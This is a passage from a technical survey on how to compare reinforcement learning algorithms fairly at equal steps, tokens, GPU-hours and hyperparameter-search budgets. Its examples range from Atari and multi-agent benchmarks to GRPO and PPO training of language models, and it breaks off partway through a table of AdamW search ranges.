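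Salimans and colleagues compared their method, evolution strategies, with A3C on Atari at roughly equal computation, using one-hour runs of their method and published one-day runs of A3C. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C's final scores, but this was partly offset by a roughly threefold reduction in computation, because the method has no value network and does not calculate gradients through the policy. A3C was therefore ahead when measured by steps, the two were nearly level by computation, and evolution strategies was far ahead by hours, provided enough processors were available.

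Core-hours also include idle time, such as when workers in evolution strategies wait for the longest episode to finish before they update. Salimans and colleagues suggest capping episodes at twice the average length, which keeps the processors busy more than half the time even in the worst case.

### Thousands of environments under a safety limit

Parallel training can require changes to the algorithm, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) illustrates. In safe reinforcement learning, an agent has to earn reward while keeping a second total, the cost, within a limit. In the study's tasks, a simulated point robot or car drives to a series of goals. Each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the average cost of a 1,000-step episode should not exceed 25.

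Existing programs run a few environments to the end of each episode, so they can add up the episode's total cost. Lim and Yoo ran thousands of environments for only ten steps between updates. When they relied on the cost of the last completed episode, average costs rose to 55 for the point robot and 66 for the car. They solved this by starting the environments at different stages of the episode, so that the ten-step fragments together covered all 1,000 steps. They also tightened the cost limit by a safety margin that shrinks as the number of samples grows. The parallel version therefore differs from the standard one in how it estimates and limits cost, as well as in speed.

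At equal steps, the standard setting generally earned more reward. In wall-clock time, training with 8,000 environments reached a similar reward much faster and kept closer to the cost limit. Lim and Yoo present this comparison as learning curves and don't give a number for the speed-up. They do report average costs for the parallel runs. With constrained policy optimisation, one of their three algorithms, and the tightened limit, all six averages were below 25.

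| Environments | Total steps | Reward, point | Relative time, point | Reward, car | Relative time, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 million | 7.6 | 1.0 | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 20 million | 13.4 | 1.7 | 24.4 | 1.9 |
| 8,000 | 40 million | 18.8 | 3.2 | 29.6 | 3.9 |

Every run had 500 updates, so runs with four times as many environments took four times as many steps. For the car, the larger run took 3.9 times as long, so the processor must have been almost fully occupied with 2,000 environments. The rows are equal only in their number of updates, and the larger runs scored higher after more experience and more time.

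A better test of parallelism holds both steps and updates fixed. With 2,000 environments and 40 steps between updates, the total is again 40 million steps, but the rewards were 16.4 for the point robot and 26.8 for the car. Training with 8,000 environments did better on both tasks and took 20 per cent less time for the point robot and 2 per cent less for the car. Without the safety margin, the two setups earned nearly the same rewards, so most of the benefit came from having more samples at each stage of the episode, which allowed a smaller margin.

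### On-policy and off-policy learning

On-policy algorithms discard experience that off-policy algorithms would reuse, so giving both the same number of steps puts on-policy algorithms at a disadvantage. To compensate, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many steps when they compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks for teams of agents in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. On-policy algorithms had 20 million steps, against 2 million for off-policy algorithms, in navigation and food-gathering tasks, and 40 million against 4 million in StarCraft battles and a simulated warehouse.

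Papoudakis and colleagues call the adjustment fair because on-policy algorithms need more data but are not generally slower, provided the simulator is reasonably fast. Their argument amounts to replacing equal steps with roughly equal hours. If simulation takes s seconds per step, and learning takes c_on or c_off seconds per step, the two runs last equally long when

10 × (s + c_on) = s + c_off, or c_off = 9s + 10 × c_on.

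The off-policy algorithm must therefore spend more than nine times as long learning from a step as simulating it. If it spends less, the on-policy run lasts longer, and the additional steps give the on-policy algorithm an advantage instead of equalising the hours. The right ratio of steps depends on the simulator, but Papoudakis and colleagues used a ratio of ten in environments ranging from tiny matrix games to StarCraft, so it is unlikely to have equalised hours in all of them. They report a total of 138,916 CPU-hours, which doesn't show how much time each kind of algorithm used.

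Some fields lack fast simulators. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (Becktepe, Franz and colleagues, 2026) presents simulations of air and other fluids in which one step takes between 0.29 and 52.89 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Even at 0.29 seconds per step, running 2 million steps one after another would take about a week, and 20 million would take over two months. Allowing an algorithm ten times as many steps would therefore be very generous in this field. Yet Becktepe and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 75 per cent of flow-control studies relied on PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

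The allowance makes some of the benchmark's results hard to interpret. In the warehouse, agents earn a reward only when they complete a delivery. Two multi-agent versions of PPO scored between about 20 and 49 on the three warehouse tasks, while every off-policy algorithm scored below 1. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that rewards were too rare for several of the off-policy methods to learn from. But the on-policy algorithms also had ten times as many steps in which to find a reward, and the design cannot separate these explanations. Extra steps alone were not enough, since COMA, another on-policy algorithm, had the same 40 million steps and never scored above 1.2.

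A win is more informative when the winner trained for fewer steps. In one StarCraft battle, the off-policy algorithm VDN scored 18.5 after 4 million steps, while the best on-policy algorithm scored 17.8 after 40 million. The gap is small, but the difference in steps can't have caused it, because the on-policy algorithm had more. Readers can also compare the algorithms at equal steps by checking the on-policy learning curves at 4 million.

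### Learning with and without planning

Planning with a learned model adds computation that a step budget does not count. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt, which plans this way, with MR.Q, which learns to predict the environment but uses the predictions only to train its network. Both had 10 million steps across a large set of tasks, whereas earlier work had typically used 100 million.

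MR.Q matched or beat Newt at equal steps and took less wall-clock time, so measuring the budget in time instead of steps would not reverse the result. The shorter budget could still have favoured MR.Q if Newt learned more slowly but eventually performed better. Obando-Ceron and colleagues therefore extended selected runs to 50 million steps, and MR.Q stayed ahead. This makes the result more convincing, although 50 million steps is only half the earlier budget.

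### Centralised and independent training of several agents

In independent training, each agent learns from its own observations and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Centralised training gives the learning algorithm extra information, usually through a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the state of the whole environment. The agents still act on their own observations, so they do not need the critic after training.

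Papoudakis and colleagues tested two pairs of algorithms that are almost identical apart from the critic. IPPO and MAPPO are the independent and centralised versions of PPO, and IA2C and MAA2C are the corresponding versions of an older algorithm related to A3C. All four are on-policy and had the same number of steps, so the tenfold allowance doesn't affect these comparisons.

| Task | IPPO (independent) | MAPPO (centralised) | IA2C (independent) | MAA2C (centralised) |
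|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 19.8 | 27.0 | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 31.8 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 32.5 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 20.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| StarCraft, "corridor" | 18.0 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 9.0 |

Centralised training helped most with four robots, which can block each other in narrow passages outside their field of view. With two robots it made little difference, and in one StarCraft battle the independent IA2C scored twice as much as its centralised counterpart. When algorithms are compared at equal steps, the centralised ones get more information per step, and processing it may take more computation. They also need a simulator that reveals the full state during training, which is usually easy to provide in a game but may be impossible with physical robots.

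Counting steps is ambiguous when there are several agents. If four agents act at once, one environment step produces four agents' worth of experience. Under parameter sharing, all the agents use one network, which can learn from all their experience. Papoudakis and colleagues found that sharing raised average returns in every type of environment except the matrix games, though the differences in these averages did not appear statistically significant.

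In a more extreme case, one of the fluid simulations uses 12 heaters to control a layer of fluid. A single agent can set all 12 using every sensor, or 12 agents can each set one using nearby sensors. A simulator step takes the same time either way, but it gives 12 local experiences to a policy shared by the 12 agents and one experience to a single agent. Comparing the two approaches at equal simulator steps is reasonable because simulation takes the most compute, but they don't learn from equal amounts of data.

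### Online and offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience, without acting in the environment. Researchers can easily give two offline algorithms the same data and number of updates, but the algorithms can still take different amounts of time to train. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found that a million updates on one GPU took from 1.7 to 22 minutes, depending on the algorithm. The code made an even larger difference, with conservative Q-learning (CQL) taking 9.8 minutes in their program and 204 in an older library.

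A comparison between offline and online learning also has to account for collecting the data. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) trained SAC online to create policies for recording data, then collected up to 9,999 episodes. In an industrial simulator with 1,000 steps per episode, that is about 10 million environment steps. Leaving these steps out of the budget is reasonable if the data already exists, as it might in a factory, but not if someone has to collect it for training.

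After training 30 policies with different hyperparameters, an experimenter usually finds the best one by running them all in the real environment, which is easier to overlook than the training itself. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore define an online evaluation budget, the number of policies the experimenter may test. They score an algorithm by the average result of testing that many policies at random and keeping the best. They applied this to published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

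| Policies tested | Behavioural cloning | CQL | CRR | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 | 1,013 | 883 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 | 1,339 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 | 1,477 | 1,318 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 | 1,545 | 1,439 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 | 1,636 | 1,691 |
| All | 2,179 (of 3) | 2,832 (of 30) | 1,668 (of 12) | 1,795 (of 12) |

Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, illustrates the calculation. Its averages imply that the three policies scored about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. Testing one at random gives their mean, 1,794. Testing two gives one of three equally likely pairs, whose better members score 1,813, 2,179 and 2,179, for an average of 2,057. Testing all three always finds the best, at 2,179. A budget curve plots these averages against the number of policies tested.

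CQL's best score is 653 points higher than behavioural cloning's, but behavioural cloning does better with up to three tests, and its best score is still above CQL's average with four. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov conclude that CQL is preferable only with a larger budget. That may be right, but the data contain only three configurations of behavioural cloning, so its score with eight tests is unknown. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN, two other offline algorithms, also reverses, and theirs is a cleaner comparison because both had 12 configurations. CRR leads with four tests and BREMEN with eight.

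In their own experiments on energy management, finance and industrial control, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave each algorithm an equal hyperparameter search. Behavioural cloning was again competitive when they allowed few tests. They also tried using the recorded data to choose which policies to test. No way of choosing was best everywhere, and choosing at random was sometimes just as good, so testing in the real environment is hard to avoid.

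A budget counted in policies doesn't specify how long to test each one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged over 100 episodes per policy, or 100,000 steps at 1,000 steps per episode. Jackson and colleagues count individual episodes instead, since a real robot or factory may allow very few. They train 20 policies with hyperparameters drawn from a fixed range and record many episodes of each. From these recordings, they simulate an experimenter who has eight of the policies and a limited number of episodes to choose between them.

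The simulated experimenter follows a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials among options whose results are noisy. The rule adds a bonus to each policy's average return so far, and the bonus is larger for policies it has tried less. It runs the policy with the highest total for one episode, updates the average and repeats. When the budget runs out, Jackson and colleagues take the policy that looks best and score it by its true average return. They repeat the simulation 500 times with different sets of eight policies.

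More testing sometimes led to worse choices at first. Jackson and colleagues trace this to "distractor" policies, which have a lower average return than the best policies but occasionally score higher. Suppose one policy always scores 100, and three others score 60 or 120 with equal probability, for an average of 90. After one episode of each, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one of the worse policies has scored 120 and looks best. Further episodes correct the mistake. Measuring the evaluation budget by the number of policies tested, with a reliable score for each, would hide this effect.

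Across nine datasets, no algorithm was consistently best. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of episodes on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Three model-based algorithms, whose original papers had used only walking or running tasks, never ranked above sixth out of ten on the datasets with other kinds of tasks.

Jackson and colleagues also require each algorithm to keep the same hyperparameter ranges on every dataset. If designers could choose new ranges for each dataset, they could use earlier tests to narrow the search without counting those tests towards the budget. Moving from unlimited testing to a small budget shifts the advantage from algorithms that do very well with a few rare configurations to those that work with almost any configuration.

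The table gives the unit that researchers usually match for each pair of training modes, along with the main inequalities that remain.

| Pair | Unit usually matched | What it leaves unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Serial and parallel | Hours | Number of processors and environment steps; favours parallel training |
| On-policy and off-policy | Environment steps, sometimes with an allowance for on-policy | Updates and hours; equal steps favour off-policy learning, and a large allowance can favour on-policy |
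| With and without planning | Environment steps | Computation per step; favours planning |
| Centralised and independent | Environment steps | Information available in training and computation per update; favours centralised training |
| Online and offline | Updates or data, between offline algorithms | Time per update, the cost of collecting data and tests of candidate policies; ignoring data and tests favours offline learning |

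## Equal compute in reinforcement learning for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token is an action and a complete answer is an episode. The reward usually comes at the end, for example from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Papers on language models use "training step" for a cycle in which the model generates a batch of answers and learns from them. One training step can therefore contain millions of actions, and the compute it uses depends on how long the answers are.

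### The cost of a training step

In each training step, the model generates several answers to each problem in a batch, and a program scores them. Checking a numerical answer takes almost no time, but scoring an agent that repairs software requires running tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The trainer then updates the model, which requires a forward and a backward pass for the tokens the model learns from. Finally, the trainer copies the new weights to the program that generates answers.

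PPO also has to train a critic, a network that estimates future reward and is often about as large as the language model itself. PPO uses the critic's estimates to give more credit to tokens that raise the expected reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives every token of an answer the same advantage,

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

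If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token then gets an advantage of 1.73 if its answer is correct and −0.58 if it is wrong. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them even though they took time to generate.

The GPU time for one training step is roughly

G × g + A × (a + c) + v,

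where G is the number of tokens generated and A the number the model learns from. The times per token are g for generation, a for updating the model and c for updating the critic, which is zero in GRPO. Scoring and copying weights take v. The times per token are not really constant, since large batches make generation cheaper and long answers make each token dearer.

The largest part of the compute budget depends on the task. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, and updates took 61 per cent of GRPO's time. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that typed commands into a terminal for up to 64 turns, and generation took about 80 per cent of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours.

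### Equal steps, equal tokens and equal hours

The same algorithm can use very different amounts of compute over the same number of training steps. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion weights on two sets of 100 counting problems, one easy and one of mixed difficulty. Each run took 300 steps and generated 19,200 answers. A run on the easy set generated 12.4 million answer tokens and took about 5.2 GPU-hours, while a run on the mixed set generated 23.0 million and took about 9.0.

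Answer length also changes during training, by an amount that depends on the algorithm, because many models learn to write longer reasoning. A fixed number of steps gives more compute to the algorithm with longer answers. A fixed number of tokens removes that advantage, but it counts a token that the model only generates the same as one it also learns from.

Singh and colleagues measured the extra generation needed for a dense reward, which credits individual parts of a solution as well as the final answer. To compute their Monte-Carlo version, they cut each answer at five points and had the model write four new continuations from each cut. A passage gets extra credit if continuations succeed more often after it than before it. The continuations make up 91 per cent of all the tokens generated, but the model is never trained on them.

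With 12.25 million tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates in 0.43 hours on one H200 GPU, while training with the Monte-Carlo reward made only 50 updates in 0.14 hours. The shares of time that Singh and colleagues report imply that updating on a token took a little over twice as long as generating one in a continuation. The table gives accuracy with the Monte-Carlo reward minus accuracy with plain GRPO, in percentage points, over twelve seeds.

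| Compared at | 4 continuations per cut | 2 continuations | 1 continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | −14.9 | −11.2 | −6.8 |
| Equal training time | −7.8 | −5.1 | −2.2 |

At equal updates, the version with four continuations was 1.5 points ahead. A paper that plotted accuracy against updates would have recommended it.

The equal-time comparison stops when the faster method runs out of tokens, after about eight minutes with four continuations. A method that learns slowly at first might still catch up, so Singh and colleagues ran a longer study with longer answers and eight seeds, and preregistered the hypotheses and main comparisons. They gave four dense-reward methods as much time as GRPO needed to use up its tokens, 1.29 hours on an A100. Two methods trailed GRPO by 3.3 and 5.2 points. The other two each trailed by 1.1 points, and for one of them the difference could easily have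 been chance.

A similar method for software repair kept its advantage when training time was equal. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) restore the agent's environment at up to four decisions in each attempt, try one different action at each, and use the difference in final reward as credit. With 24,000 attempts, GRPO used 188 GPU-hours and solved 36.4 per cent of the test tasks, while the replay method used 321 GPU-hours and solved 41.7 per cent. Training GRPO for as long as the replay method raised its score to only 36.7 per cent. Replays added 71 per cent to the compute, whereas the Monte-Carlo continuations multiplied the number of tokens more than tenfold.

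Matching tokens came much closer to matching time when Singh and colleagues tested a method for choosing training problems. At each step, their filter predicts the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems and selects eight for training, mostly those with a chance near one half, because these are the most likely to produce both right and wrong answers. The prediction takes time but generates no tokens.

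Across nine combinations of model and problem set, with 12 to 36 seeds each, filtered runs took between 5 per cent less and 17 per cent more time than plain GRPO runs with the same number of tokens. Differences of this size matter when the gains are small. On the two models where the filter helped on the main problem set, it gained 1.7 and 0.8 points at equal tokens, but only 1.0 and 0.5 at equal time. The gains at equal tokens came from preregistered studies, but the comparison at equal time was exploratory.

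### PPO and GRPO at matched cost

PPO spends compute on a critic at every step, but it may need fewer answers to learn the same amount. To test this, Wei and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO the same update rule except for the advantages and varied the number of answers per update (the batch size). They trained one model on mathematics with three seeds and another as a terminal agent with one seed. The table shows the terminal agents' average test scores after 200 steps. The two versions of PPO differ in how much they rely on the critic's predictions.

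| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, more reliance on critic | PPO, less reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Each row holds the number of steps and attempts equal but doesn't count the critic's compute. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated the GPU-hours for each run, including generation, model and critic updates, and weight copying. They excluded evaluation, saving the model, idle time and the sandboxes' processor time.

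Idle time is hard to account for. When terminal agents are trained, some GPUs generate attempts while others update the model, and either group may have to wait for the other. Wei and colleagues estimated every run's GPU time from its token count, assuming 1,583 tokens per second per GPU, the fastest speed they achieved when replaying recorded attempts. This prevents a poor division of the GPUs from determining the result of the comparison. However, anyone who rents GPUs also pays for the idle ones, so the estimate is a lower bound on the real bill.

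By this estimate, PPO with 128 attempts per update scored 33.8 using 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. With 2,048 attempts, the two scored nearly the same, and GRPO used 18 to 29 per cent less compute. In mathematics too, the critic justified its extra compute only at small budgets.

The estimate also omits the stage in which Wei and colleagues trained the critic before PPO began. All PPO runs in a setting shared this stage, which took about 0.5 GPU-hours for mathematics and 50 for terminal agents. Someone training a single terminal agent would have to run the whole stage, which would raise PPO's total from 91 to 141 GPU-hours. That is still less than half of GRPO's 342, so the conclusion for small budgets still holds. At large budgets, including the stage would only increase GRPO's advantage.

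The terminal results are weaker evidence because each comes from one training run. The published standard errors describe repeated tests of the same trained agent, so they leave out the variation between seeds. Wei and colleagues used one learning rate for the model at every batch size. Larger batches often work better with a higher rate, so tuning the rate for each batch size might move the point at which GRPO catches up.

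### Where the clock starts

Critic pretraining changed the total compute but not which algorithm performed best. A longer preliminary stage can change both. Before reinforcement learning, many language models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate worked solutions. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called TRAPO that combines the two stages. It gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution when the model struggles, trains it to imitate that part, and applies reinforcement learning to the rest.

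The obvious baseline for TRAPO is supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. This two-stage method used 1,176 GPU-hours in total, including 336 for the supervised stage, while TRAPO used 712. But when Su and colleagues compared progress at equal GPU-hours, they counted the two-stage method's hours only from the start of reinforcement learning, which left out the supervised stage.

| GPU-hours on this clock | Average reward, two stages | Average reward, TRAPO |
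|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.650 | 0.601 |
| 160 | 0.712 | 0.684 |
| 240 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| 320 | 0.710 | 0.722 |
| 400 | 0.732 | 0.768 |

Starting the clock after the supervised stage leaves out 336 GPU-hours of the two-stage method's compute, and on that clock the method leads at 80 and 160 GPU-hours. If the supervised stage were counted, the two-stage method would not yet have begun reinforcement learning at 320 GPU-hours. At 400 it would have had only 64 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and its reward would probably be about 0.65 or less, against TRAPO's 0.768. Leaving out the supervised stage therefore favours the two-stage method, but TRAPO is ahead at 400 GPU-hours either way.

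Where to start counting compute depends on what the user already has. If they download a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning, that stage uses no extra compute, just as existing recordings use none in offline learning. A user who starts from a base model needs compute for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Neither total includes the compute used to generate the expert solutions, which came from the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. This omission has little effect on the comparison between the two methods, since both use the solutions, but it favours both over plain GRPO, which used 544 GPU-hours and no expert solutions.

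The rewards in the table are averages over training batches, not test scores. If they include answers that began with part of an expert's solution, they overstate TRAPO's performance. On five mathematics benchmarks, the final average scores were 56.6 for TRAPO, 54.3 for the two-stage method and 50.4 for GRPO, but the runs used different amounts of total compute.

### Tuning when one run is expensive

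Random search is rare in this field because each run takes so much compute. Trying 20 configurations of the 342 GPU-hour GRPO run, with one seed each, would take 6,840 GPU-hours, about a third of what Wei and colleagues used for all their language-model experiments. PPO would need a separate search.

Most researchers inherit their settings instead. Wei and colleagues took the model's learning rate from earlier work and searched only over two learning rates for the critic and one or two passes over each batch. This gave PPO a little tuning that GRPO did not get. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, gave GRPO and their modified version the same optimiser, token budget, 900 steps and 16 answers per problem. Their modification adds almost no computation, so equal steps mean roughly equal compute as long as the answers have similar lengths. But the two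 methods may still not be equally well tuned, because settings that suit one may not suit the other.

A second substitute is to vary one factor at a time. Su and colleagues tried six values of the setting that limits how strongly TRAPO imitates unlikely tokens. In shorter runs of 100 steps, they also varied the amount of expert help, the rule for giving it and the grouping of answers. Such tests take little compute but can miss good combinations of settings. Su and colleagues' tests covered only TRAPO's own settings, and they judged the six values on the same five benchmarks as the final results. If that test guided the choice of value, it gave TRAPO an advantage the other methods lacked.

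Researchers can also tune on small models. Singh and colleagues completed 1,668 runs on models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, using less than one GPU-hour per run on average. However, their results suggest that settings tuned on one model may not transfer to another. Doubling GRPO's learning rate raised accuracy by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B but lowered it by about three points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Chaudhry's main comparison is a harder case because only one method had a hyperparameter search. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the original model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Chaudhry tried nine configurations of the fine-tuning method on each of three problem sets, combining three learning rates with three numbers of passes over the data. Chaudhry ran GRPO with a single recipe, which Bauer and colleagues had published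 for the same kind of problem. The "selected" set contains the problems that the original model solved sometimes but not always.

| Problems and method | Final runs, GPU-hours | Search, GPU-hours | Total with evaluation | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, fine-tuning | 21.3 | 30.1 | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| Easy, GRPO | 15.5 | 0 | 18.5 | 74.3 |
| Mixed, fine-tuning | 7.0 | 22.1 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
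| Mixed, GRPO | 27.1 | 0 | 32.0 | 78.8 |
| Selected, fine-tuning | 5.9 | 18.5 | 26.3 | 66.9 |
| Selected, GRPO | 25.1 | 0 | 29.4 | 77.8 |

The unequal search favours fine-tuning, as Chaudhry acknowledges. Chaudhry justifies it by arguing that a poorly tuned baseline then cannot explain a win for GRPO. This argument is good given the result, since GRPO won by 8 to 11 points without any search. If fine-tuning had won, the experiment could not have shown whether GRPO merely needed a better learning rate.

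Counting the search also changes which side appears to have had more compute. On the mixed problems, GRPO's final runs used nearly four times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning's, but the totals with the search included are almost equal. GRPO's hours include sampling because it generates its answers during training. Fine-tuning's totals exclude sampling, which Chaudhry metered separately because all the fine-tuning runs shared it. The table also omits any tuning that Bauer and colleagues did to arrive at GRPO's recipe.

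Even after tuning, the fine-tuning method scored barely higher than the original model's 67.3 per cent. Chaudhry suggests that the method's design may be partly responsible. It sampled answers only once, from the original model, and only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers it kept from the mixed set were for hard problems. Tuning the learning rate or number of passes would not correct this. Sampling again from the improved model, for three rounds in total, raised accuracy on the selected problems by 3.2 points and closed about 30 per cent of the gap to GRPO.

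Singh and colleagues came closer to equal tuning when they tested whether their problem filter was just compensating for a low learning rate. They trained both plain GRPO and the filtered version on Qwen2.5-1.5B with three learning rates: the original constant rate, a doubled constant rate, and a rate that started at twice the original and fell steadily to zero. The doubled constant rate hurt both methods. Plain GRPO did best with the falling rate, and the filtered version did best with the original rate.

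When each method uses its best schedule, the filter's lead is 0.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 1.2. When both used the original rate, the lead was 0.8 points over 60 seeds, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. Singh and colleagues tried only three schedules and note that they designed none of them for the filter. But both methods had the same search, and it was enough to make the filter's gain hard to distinguish from zero, even though that gain had held up in three preregistered studies.

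## Random hyperparameter search with a fixed allowance

Singh and colleagues ran a very small search, trying three learning-rate schedules for each method. When training runs need less compute, an experimenter can give every algorithm dozens or even thousands of randomly drawn configurations and compare the best one found for each. A random search needs no further judgement once it has started, so the experimenter can't tune a favourite algorithm more carefully than the others. The experimenter can also calculate the search's chances of success in advance with simple arithmetic.

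### The procedure

A random search with a fixed allowance has five steps:

1. Choose a range for each hyperparameter and a probability distribution over that range.
2. Draw a configuration at random, without regard to earlier draws or their results.
3. Train the configuration with k seeds and average the scores.
4. Repeat until the allowance runs out. The allowance can be a number of trials or an amount of machine time.
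5. Keep the configuration with the highest average and train it again with new seeds for the final comparison, because the highest average in a search is partly luck.

Learning rates usually need to be sampled on a logarithmic scale. If every value between 0.00001 and 0.01 were equally likely, 90 per cent of the draws would be above 0.001 and fewer than 1 per cent below 0.0001. But doubling a learning rate roughly doubles the size of each update, whether the rate is small or large, so the search should sample small values as thoroughly as large ones. The experimenter therefore draws an exponent uniformly between −5 and −2 and raises 10 to that power, which puts a third of the draws in each tenfold band.

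The effect of some hyperparameters, such as momentum (the weight an optimiser gives to its past updates), depends on their distance from 1. Raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the optimiser average over about ten times as many updates, while raising it by the same amount from 0.5 to 0.59 changes little. Most of the searches in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* therefore draw 1 minus the momentum on a log scale.

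Because the draws are independent, an experimenter can also stop at any time, add computers halfway through, or abandon a trial when a computer fails, and still have a complete random search (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012, *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*). A trial can be abandoned only if the failure has nothing to do with its configuration. If a run crashes because its learning rate is too high, the crash is a result, and replacing that configuration with a fresh draw would give the algorithm an extra trial.

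### Why not use a grid?

A grid search tests every combination of a few chosen values. Suppose an experimenter has nine trials for two hyperparameters, the learning rate and the size of the replay buffer, and only the learning rate affects the score. A grid of three learning rates by three buffer sizes tests only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random draws test nine different learning rates.

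If the good learning rates fill a tenth of the range on a log scale and could lie anywhere in it, three fixed values have at most a one-in-three chance of including a good one. Nine random draws have a 61 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61). The case for random search depends on not knowing which hyperparameters matter, because an experimenter who knew that the buffer size was irrelevant could do better by testing nine evenly spaced learning rates.

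Bergstra and Bengio tuned seven hyperparameters of small neural networks on eight image-recognition datasets and estimated how strongly each affected accuracy. Only one to four of them mattered on any dataset. The learning rate always did, but the others varied, with the number of hidden units important on one dataset and the penalty on large weights on another. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes 256 trials, and the experimenter would still have to guess which four to include.

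Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. When Bergstra and Bengio added options for preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, because many of the new options were harmful. But with 64 or more trials, it found better networks than the smaller search space contained.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, they trained policies on recorded data from 114 datasets. The performance of most algorithms depended mainly on one to three hyperparameters, and these differed between datasets.

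Random search does less well when many hyperparameters matter at once. Bergstra and Bengio also tuned deep belief networks, an older type of neural network with up to 32 hyperparameters. They compared 128 random trials with an expert-guided manual search that averaged 41 trials. Random search did better on one dataset, equally well on four and worse on three.

### The odds of a good draw

Imagine ranking every configuration in the search space by its true average score. By definition, one random draw has probability q of landing in the top fraction q, and probability 1 − q of missing it. Since the draws are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one lands in the top fraction is therefore

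1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 60 draws, the chance of getting at least one configuration from the top 5 per cent is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. For the same chance of reaching the top 1 per cent, the experimenter needs about 300 draws.

A second formula gives the average rank of the best draw. Let a configuration's quantile be the fraction of the search space that it beats, so that a random draw's quantile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below x only if all n do, which has probability x^n. Averaging over this distribution gives an expected quantile of

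n / (n + 1).

Intuitively, n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the highest point is, on average, 1/(n + 1) below 1.

| Draws | Chance of reaching the top 5% | Chance of reaching the top 1% | Expected quantile of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 46% | 11% | 0.92 |
| 32 | 81% | 28% | 0.97 |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 0.98 |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.997 |

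These figures assume that the search recognises the best configuration it has drawn. With noisy scores it will sometimes keep a worse one.

Some searches replace independent draws with quasi-random sequences, which spread the points more evenly. In simulations by Bergstra and Bengio, where the target filled 1 per cent of the search space, the best of these sequences found it slightly more often than independent draws. But the points in such a sequence depend on one another, so the formulas above no longer hold exactly, and losing one trial can leave a gap.

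Neither formula depends on the number of hyperparameters, so sixty draws have the same chance of reaching the top 5 per cent whether an algorithm has two or twenty. But both formulas describe how a configuration ranks within the chosen ranges, not how well it scores. If all the learning rates in the range are far too high, even the top 5 per cent of configurations will perform badly.

### Search ranges as a hidden budget

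*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* compares two random searches for the optimiser AdamW that differ only in their ranges. One uses narrow ranges, and the other uses broad ranges that contain them. Each search had 20 trials, simulated by repeatedly drawing groups of 20 from 100 real results. The table gives the ranges and the median results on four of the eight tasks.

| | Narrow search | Broad search |
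|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.000005 to 0.02 |
| Weight decay (pull of the weights towards zero) | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.000005 to 2 |
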